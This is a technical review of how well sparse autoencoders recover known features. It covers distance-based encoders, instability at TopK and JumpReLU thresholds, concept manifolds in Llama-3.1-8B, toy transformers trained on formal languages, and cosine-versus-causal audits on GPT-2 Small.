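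On the six clusters, SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1.0 for both near and far ones, although it seemed to split one cluster in two. On the second data set, at one setting, the number of active latents almost exactly matched the number of directions in each cluster. SpaDE also had the best detectors for ten classes of photographs in activations from DINOv2, with an F1 of 1.0 for four of them.

These tests suit SpaDE unusually well because a distance-based encoder should work best on well-separated clusters. Hindupur and colleagues say they considered only mutually exclusive concepts and that SpaDE may not be the best choice in other settings. When several features are active at once, an activation may be far from every feature it contains.

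### How far a code can jump

Encoders also differ in how much the code changes when the activation changes slightly. An encoder's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in the code to the change in the activation.

ReLU never moves two lists of scores further apart, and neither does projection onto any convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. SpaDE's set is also convex, so its code changes continuously, though quickly if λ is large. TopK's set isn't convex. With k = 1, it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them.

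Suppose the two largest scores change from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). With k = 1, the code jumps from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), about 100 times as far as the scores moved. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes how TopK codes change linearly as long as the same latents stay in the top k, but when one latent replaces another, their coefficients each jump by about the cutoff.

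The size of the jump in the reconstruction depends on the angle between the two atoms. With a cutoff of 1, the reconstruction moves by 1.41 if they are perpendicular, but only by 0.45 if their cosine is 0.9. Swapping similar atoms barely affects the reconstruction, even though a different latent is active.

*AbsTopK* (2025) explains JumpReLU's jump by treating all three rules as trade-offs between staying close to the scores and keeping a sparsity penalty low. Keeping a score v makes its latent active, which adds a penalty of λ, while setting it to zero adds an error of v²/2. The best choice is therefore to keep v when it is above √(2λ). At that threshold, a tiny change in the score switches the output between 0 and about √(2λ).

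If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, nearby activations have true codes that are close together. So when an encoder's code jumps by 1 between two nearby activations, at least one of its codes is wrong by about 0.5. The jump does no harm if no activations fall near the encoder's threshold, which can happen when active features are always much stronger than the interference.

Continuous rules avoid the jump but distort the strengths. If a continuous rule outputs zero for scores up to 1, its output must rise from zero at that point, so a ReLU with a bias of −1 turns a score of 1.2 into 0.2. A steeper slope just above the threshold would shrink the strengths less, but a very steep slope is almost a jump.

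Solvers face a similar choice when atoms overlap. If two atoms with a cosine of 0.98 are both active, a small error in the activation can move the optimal code by about seven times as much. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits this movement by adding an L2 penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients, added to half the squared error, the factor of seven falls to about 1.2. But if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the code becomes about (0.56, 0.39), ignoring any L1 penalty, so the second feature wrongly appears active.

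Chen and colleagues note that JumpReLU works well in experiments despite violating the smoothness conditions in their recovery theory, so smoothness isn't essential for good results in practice. Reconstruction quality doesn't indicate how stable the choice of latents is. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the scores of JumpReLU autoencoders before the threshold. Among seven autoencoders with similar sparsity, explained variance ranged from 0.68 to 0.79, while the stability of the selected latents ranged only from 0.71 to 0.72, where 1 means identical selections.

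### Encoding a reconstruction again

An unstable encoder can give poor codes even when the dictionary is right. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, gives two bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on how much the atoms overlap and how sparse the codes are. The lower bound comes from instability when the autoencoder encodes and decodes repeatedly.

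The three directions 120 degrees apart show how repeated encoding can go wrong. If we decode (1, 1, 0) with the true atoms, a correct encoder would return the same code. A ReLU encoder that reads along those atoms returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead. Each further round of decoding and encoding halves the code again, so the next result is (0.25, 0.25, 0).

The paper's remedy is a "latent self-consistency" penalty that works with existing architectures. A natural version would re-encode each reconstruction and penalise any change in the code. The abstract reports consistent improvements on synthetic and real data but doesn't give their size.

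A penalty of that form would discourage the shrinking in the example, but it couldn't detect every wrong code. When the reconstruction is perfect, encoding it again must give the same code, whether or not that code is correct. The absorbed dictionary from the parent and child example reconstructs every input perfectly, so its penalty would be zero.

### Concepts that form a curve

All the planted features so far were single directions, except for the clusters in this section. Some concepts in language models seem to form curves or surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that differed mainly in one continuous quantity. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface.

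These shapes also affected the model's output. When the group moved an activation step by step from one region of a curve to the next, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. For temperature, probability shifted through words ranging from "freezing" to "burning".

In the generative model for such concepts, each active concept contributes a point on its own manifold, and the activation is the sum of these points. The usual sum of directions is the special case in which every manifold is a straight line from the origin.

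Dictionary recovery must be redefined for concepts that form a circle. A single angle specifies any point on a circle, so the circle has one intrinsic dimension, but it spans two dimensions of activation space. Any two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane describe it equally well, so there is no true direction to compare with a dictionary atom. The data can determine at most the plane and the curve within it.

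Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most k atoms can reconstruct every point on it, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold takes up. For a circle, k is 2. They prove that low reconstruction error leads to capture if such a group spans the manifold's space and every two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle.

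The proof uses an idealised solver that can return negative coefficients, while ordinary sparse autoencoders can't. Non-negative combinations of two atoms cover only the wedge between them, so they explain less than 75% of the variance of a circle centred on the origin. Covering the whole circle takes at least three atoms, and three atoms spaced evenly around it have pairwise absolute cosines of 0.5, which the theorem doesn't allow.

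### Covering a circle with a handful of atoms

In a simple example, six atoms lie on a circle of radius 1, one every 60 degrees starting at 0. A point at 20 degrees lies between the first two atoms, which have coefficients of 0.74 and 0.39. The other four coefficients are zero. As the point moves to 40 degrees, the first two coefficients swap values. In this arrangement, called tiling, each atom responds to its own stretch of the circle, and neighbouring stretches overlap.

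The six atoms would reconstruct the circle just as well if they were all rotated by 30 degrees. Two training runs could therefore both represent the circle perfectly, even though their closest atoms have a cosine of only 0.87. With three atoms, the cosine could be as low as 0.5. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. When they compared different autoencoders, individual latents matched poorly, but the autoencoders' codes represented a given manifold in similar ways.

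The table shows what happens as the number of atoms grows, assuming the best coefficients.

| Atoms on the circle | Explained variance, one active | Explained variance, two active | Average sum of coefficients, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 100% | 1.65 |
| 6 | 91% | 100% | 1.10 |
| 12 | 98% | 100% | 1.02 |

Three atoms are enough to represent a circle when two can be active at once. If only one can be active, adding atoms always reduces the error. The L1 penalty also favours splitting, so a large dictionary can divide the circle into many narrow pieces even though the circle spans only two dimensions.

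### Tests on 48 manifolds and a language model

To test capture directly, Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions. They used six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Four manifolds were active on each input, and all were rescaled to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss. The researchers then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million activations, with k from 3 to 25.

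Their main score, restricted R², measures how well a small group of atoms reconstructs one manifold's contribution:

1. Encode mixed activations in the usual way, and keep the inputs where the manifold is active.
2. Pick the atom whose direction explains most of the manifold's true contribution. Remove that part, and repeat until there are n atoms.
3. Set all other coefficients to zero and decode.
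4. Calculate the share of the true contribution's variance that the result explains.

A score near 1 means that n atoms are enough. Because the codes come from mixed activations, interference from other manifolds lowers the score.

The score was highest at about k = 4. Unrelated manifolds shared atoms when k was lower, and many redundant atoms fired for each point when it was higher.

With k = 4 and four active manifolds, each manifold has an average of one active latent, although the shapes take up an average of 2.6 dimensions. Different atoms for the same manifold must therefore often fire on different inputs. Restricted R² can still be high, because it doesn't depend on whether the chosen atoms fire together. The peak shows that a few atoms can represent a manifold fairly well, but not that they all fire together on every input.

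The 48 shapes in the data also fell just short of superposition, which Bhalla and colleagues define as manifolds taking up more dimensions in total than the space has. The shapes' dimensions add up to 126, and the space has 128. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well autoencoders separate curves when there isn't room for all of them.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the group trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens. A manifold's explained variance kept rising as they allowed more atoms, and levelled off only when the atoms well outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied. For years, some latents fired on a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade. The group calls this dilution, where many overlapping sets of atoms share one manifold. In the cleaner alternative, shattering, the atoms divide the manifold into nearly separate pieces.

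Looking at atoms one at a time would miss such a manifold, so Bhalla and colleagues tried to find the groups from the codes. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off and fitted an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. Atoms that capture a manifold together should tend to fire together, while atoms that shatter it should tend to fire separately. Dilution should produce a mixture of both.

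On the planted data, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes. On Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The cosine between atoms poorly predicted which latents belonged together. That comparison covered only three manifolds with three latents each, but the result makes sense because atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

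### Why distance fails when concepts overlap

SpaDE can represent a curve by placing prototypes along it, which works when only one curve is active at a time. When several are active, the activation is a sum of points, one from each curve, so prototypes close to the data have to represent combinations of those points.

Suppose two circles of radius 1 lie in perpendicular planes and are always active together. Every activation is then at least 1 away from either circle, and so is any prototype that coincides with an activation. Bhalla and colleagues prove this more generally for manifolds in perpendicular spaces. Representing each circle with six directions would take 12 atoms in an ordinary dictionary, but having one prototype for every combination would require 36 atoms. For four circles, the numbers are 24 and 1,296.

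Hindupur and colleagues prove that codes adding up to 1 can express any sparse sum if the data is rescaled and an atom is added at zero. This doesn't mean SpaDE will learn such a solution, because the atoms in the proof can lie far from the data, while SpaDE's training pulls its prototypes towards the data.

On Llama's activations, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% to 96% for the direction-based autoencoders. Bhalla and colleagues suggest dividing the latents into groups and making the coefficients add up to 1 within each group, so that one input could use prototypes from several curves, but they leave this to future work.

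## Trained networks whose data source is known

The experimenter generated most of the activations so far from a formula, choosing both the concepts and the directions that represented them. In a more realistic test, the experimenter trains a network on data from a known process, then trains an autoencoder on the network's activations. The experimenter still knows which concepts generated the data, but training determines how the network represents them.

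Planted features have random directions, which may look nothing like the ones networks learn. Using a trained network avoids this problem. It also lets the experimenter change a latent and see whether the network's output changes. But there is usually no true direction to compare an atom with, so nobody can measure dictionary recovery directly. And if no latent matches a concept, either the autoencoder failed to recover it or the network never represented it.

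### Brackets, arithmetic and simple English

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three artificial languages with explicit grammars.

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched sequences of two kinds of bracket. Continuing one requires a record of which brackets are still open.
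- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. A counter can track how many more expressions are needed. It starts at 1, an operator with n inputs adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For "plus 3 4" it goes to 2, then 1, then 0.
- English has 60 words in six parts of speech and a few rules for combining them. Only a noun can follow an adjective, for example.

More than 99% of the strings the networks generated were valid. The group trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the 128-dimensional activations between each network's two blocks, then looked through the latents by hand and guessed what they stood for.

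Some latents correlated strongly with the features they were guessed to represent. The correlation was 0.972 for a latent that fired when exactly one more expression was needed, and between 0.932 and 0.999 for latents for adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions. In Dyck-2, a latent that fired when the brackets were at least 11 deep had a correlation of 0.924. The group reports a latent for every part of speech, but the detailed results include none for nouns or pronouns.

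The counter is the most impressive of these because it depends on the whole sequence up to that point, whereas a latent for adjectives only has to respond to ten words. The English and Dyck-2 latents came from autoencoders in which 128 latents could be active at once, as many as the activation has dimensions, so these codes were hardly sparse.

The results depended heavily on the training setup. The table shows how often a network still produced valid output when the group replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Normalising means rescaling vectors to a standard size.

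| Setup | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, nothing normalised | 0.01% | 33% | 0.3% |
| TopK, nothing normalised | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| TopK, inputs and atoms normalised, extra bias | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised | 0.06% | 0% | 0.4% |

These figures are averages over all dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so a few bad settings can lower them. The L1 autoencoders may have trained badly, since every run lasted only 5,000 steps. Menon and colleagues write that L1 autoencoders consistently failed to find interpretable latents, although they list one that marks the last symbol of an expression with a correlation of 0.984.

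### Latents that track a concept without affecting the output

To test whether the networks used these latents, the group fixed a latent at a chosen value while the network generated text. They set the counter latent to zero, its largest observed value or minus that value on four unfinished expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The network produced exactly the number needed in every case. Fixing the adjective latent also had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on grammaticality.

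Menon and colleagues conclude that the counter latent was only correlational. That seems right for the single latent, but the network may still use the counter. Other latents may carry the same information, or the second block may recompute the counter from the individual symbols. For the adjective latent, changing one latent may also barely move the activation, because up to 128 are active. Changing every latent that tracks the concept would be a better test.

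The group then added a loss term to encourage latents with predictable effects. For two words with similar codes from the same sentence, the method blends the codes in some proportion. The loss term penalises any difference between the network's output for the blended code and its outputs for the two original codes, blended in the same proportion.

With this term, increasing an adjective latent did make nouns more common, but the share of grammatical output fell sharply once the mix of words changed noticeably. The method also found causal latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and no interpretable latents in Dyck-2 or Expr.

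The new loss term rewards latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. The network can predict the options for the next word after an adjective from the adjective alone, because they are the same wherever it appears. After a noun, the options depend on whether the noun is the subject or the object. The network has to determine this from earlier words through attention, which is much less linear. The loss therefore made some latents causal, but it also limited which concepts the autoencoder could find.

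### Simulated gene expression

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated counts of gene products in single cells. Each simulated cell starts with 100 hidden variables, which stand for programs that regulate genes. Technical noise shifts their values. The cell's type, one of 40, then switches each program on or off, leaving about 30% on. The count for each of 20,000 genes is the sum of roughly ten programs.

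Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders to compress these counts into far fewer numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed version. The table gives the highest correlations between learned features and hidden variables for a compressed version with 150 numbers. The other three methods are older ways of finding directions in data.

| Method | Programs after switching | Programs after noise, before switching | Original programs | Technical noise |
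|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The sparse autoencoder did best on the programs after switching, which directly determine the counts. Schuster describes their recovery as nearly perfect, especially with large dictionaries, but the score of 0.74 is well short of that and barely higher than that of principal component analysis. Schuster accepts that sparse autoencoders had no clear advantage over the older methods at recovering known variables, and thinks their value lies in finding unknown ones.

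Much of the failure on the original programs was unavoidable. A program that is switched off leaves no trace in the counts, so its original strength cannot be recovered in about 70% of cells. Even a perfect method could only guess the average in those cells, which limits its correlation with a typical program to about 0.55. The sparse autoencoder's 0.19 is still lower than any older method's score. Some of the true causes were lost before the data reached the network, unlike in tests with planted features, where the experimenter knows that each active feature contributes to the activation.

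Schuster compared architectures on a smaller simulation, with three hidden variables and five observed ones compressed into four numbers. A plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty gave the best balance between high correlations and few redundant latents, and TopK gave the worst. The comparison was unfair to TopK because Schuster set k to between 5% and 100% of the latents. With 400 latents, TopK had to select at least 20 per input to describe three variables, which makes redundancy very likely. Three variables also fit into four dimensions without superposition, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well each architecture separates overlapping features.

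### Two features on one line

A one-layer toy network makes it possible to combine cosine scores with interventions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, uses the small network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the feature strengths and h is the activation. The trained network stores its features along the columns of W, so a researcher can read these directions and compare them with an autoencoder's atoms.

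For each of the 22 features the network stored well, Bal found the atom with the highest absolute cosine. Bal then presented the feature alone, set the matched latent to zero, and compared the drop in the network's output for that feature with the average change in its other outputs. The median ratio was 169 in a good TopK autoencoder (k = 4) and zero in a weak one (k = 13). In the weak one, the matched latent for 17 of the 22 features did not fire on any of 500 inputs containing the feature, so setting it to zero changed nothing.

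In describing this result, Bal's abstract wrongly says that up to 77% of the features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90 are causally inert. Only one of the 17 passed, with a cosine of 0.92. The others were the nearest atoms in a poor dictionary. By a rough estimate, the best of 128 random atoms in eight dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.83 with a typical feature.

Bal attributes most of the 17 to latents that TopK drops because other latents have larger values. The sign of the match may matter just as much. If the matches are close to chance, about half of the nearest atoms by absolute cosine point away from their features, and a latent that projects activations onto such an atom gets a negative value and stays off. That alone could explain about 11 of the 17.

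The two inert matches in the good autoencoder had cosines above 0.999. Here the network had stored two features in opposite directions, d and −d, as the toy network for colours and shapes did with red and blue. At strength c, the first feature gives an activation of cd and the second gives −cd. The network can separate them because each output responds only to positive readings along its own direction.

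The autoencoder learned an atom along d. Its encoder also passes only positive readings, so the latent fires when the first feature is present and it receives c, but stays at zero when the second is present and it receives −c. The absolute cosine is almost 1 for both features, so the score counts both as recovered by the same atom.

Bal also set the latent to a negative value, which raised the output for the second feature. In one case, the increase was 310 times the average effect on other outputs. Bal concludes that an atom can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for steering it. The steering result mostly confirms that the direction is right, since the encoder can't produce negative values.

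Other latents must be reconstructing both inert features, because the autoencoder's error is too low for them to be missing. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if the network stores a feature at a length of about 1, leaving it out adds about 0.017 to the squared error. Leaving out both would add 0.033, but the average total error at k = 4 was only 0.011. The matching procedure overlooked the latents that reconstruct these features because it assigned the atom the wrong sign.

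Ignoring sign is misleading here because the strengths are always positive and the encoder is one-sided. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never form opposite pairs, so the mistake does little harm there, but trained networks can form such pairs.

### How far the audit extends

The mechanism follows from simple geometry, so it should occur wherever a network stores features in opposite pairs. The rates are much less certain. Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over rounding and the order of calculations. The good autoencoder again had two inert matches among its 22 recovered features. But the weak one now recovered 18 features, compared with an average of about two before, and only three were inert, all from opposite pairs. This change is surprisingly large for a repeat of the same experiment, and it makes the original figure of 17 unreliable.

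The repeat used a single training run per autoencoder, and Bal tested removal only with features presented one at a time. Nobody else seems to have replicated the audit, although the code is public and takes about three minutes to run.

Bal also tried the method on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. The true directions were not available, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences about the concept and eight others, and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, but the matched latent never fired for one of them. With so few concepts, this result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. One atom was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which could be due to a fault in the dictionary or in the estimated directions.

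### Supervised dictionaries as a substitute for ground truth

With a real language model, researchers can choose a narrow task whose relevant variables they already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Anna". Earlier work had traced how the model does this. The three variables that matter are the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

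They built a dictionary from labelled examples. The feature for "the answer is Anna" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one feature for each variable to the overall average gives a reconstruction with three active features. This works because the variables in their data are independent. When variables are dependent, they recommend fitting all the features together by least squares. *SAGE* (2024), a follow-up for larger autoencoders, adopts this method.

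Unlike a probe, this dictionary can also be used to edit a variable. To change the answer from Anna to Mary, the edit subtracts the feature for Anna and adds the feature for Mary. It succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with activations from a sentence that contains Mary.

An autoencoder's latents needn't correspond one-to-one with these features, so the group let each edit remove one latent and add another, and chose the pair that brought the activation closest to the real one. They also measured how much of the activation the removed latent accounted for, because a latent that stood for a whole sentence could otherwise pass the test by overwriting everything.

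TopK autoencoders with three active latents came close to the supervised dictionary. Ordinary L1 autoencoders did much worse, and L1 autoencoders trained on general web text did worse still. Freezing the atoms at random values also lowered performance significantly, so this test depends more on learned directions than some scores for partly frozen autoencoders did.

However, the TopK autoencoders had considerable advantages. The group trained them only on activations from this task, with k equal to the number of variables, and chose latents separately for each edit using the activation that the edit was supposed to produce. TopK was less competitive when the group chose latents by how well those latents detected the names.

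The labels also showed that the autoencoders mostly missed one variable, the name that appears twice. One part of the model represents both this name and the name that appears once, and removing either from it changes the output by a similar amount. In the best setting, Makelov and colleagues found latents with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names that appear once, but for only 10% of those that appear twice. The supervised features for the names that appear once were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more of the names that appear twice, which supports the idea that a stronger feature can hide a weaker one.

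A supervised dictionary is not ground truth about the model, because it depends on the variables the researchers chose, and other choices can fit the activations about equally well. Makelov and colleagues found that describing each name together with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as describing the two separately. But some natural choices failed, such as using one variable for each of the three places where a name appears.

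### What a cosine match fails to certify

An autoencoder's latents can be useful even when their cosine with supervised features is low. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that represents a name as a large component for its usual gender plus a small correction for the particular name. If the gender component is three times as long as the correction and perpendicular to it, the correction has a cosine of only 0.32 with the supervised feature for that name, but changing two latents is still enough to edit the name exactly.

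A high absolute cosine shows that an atom lies close to the feature's line, but the latent may still not fire when the feature is present, as the opposite pairs demonstrate. Researchers can check whether it does by running the encoder on a few hundred inputs that contain the feature. Even a latent that fires on the right inputs may have little effect on the output, as the counter in the arithmetic network shows, so researchers need an intervention to establish that the network uses it.

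The same gap appears when researchers rank a language model's latents without intervening on them. In one example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish". Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although zeroing the top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much.
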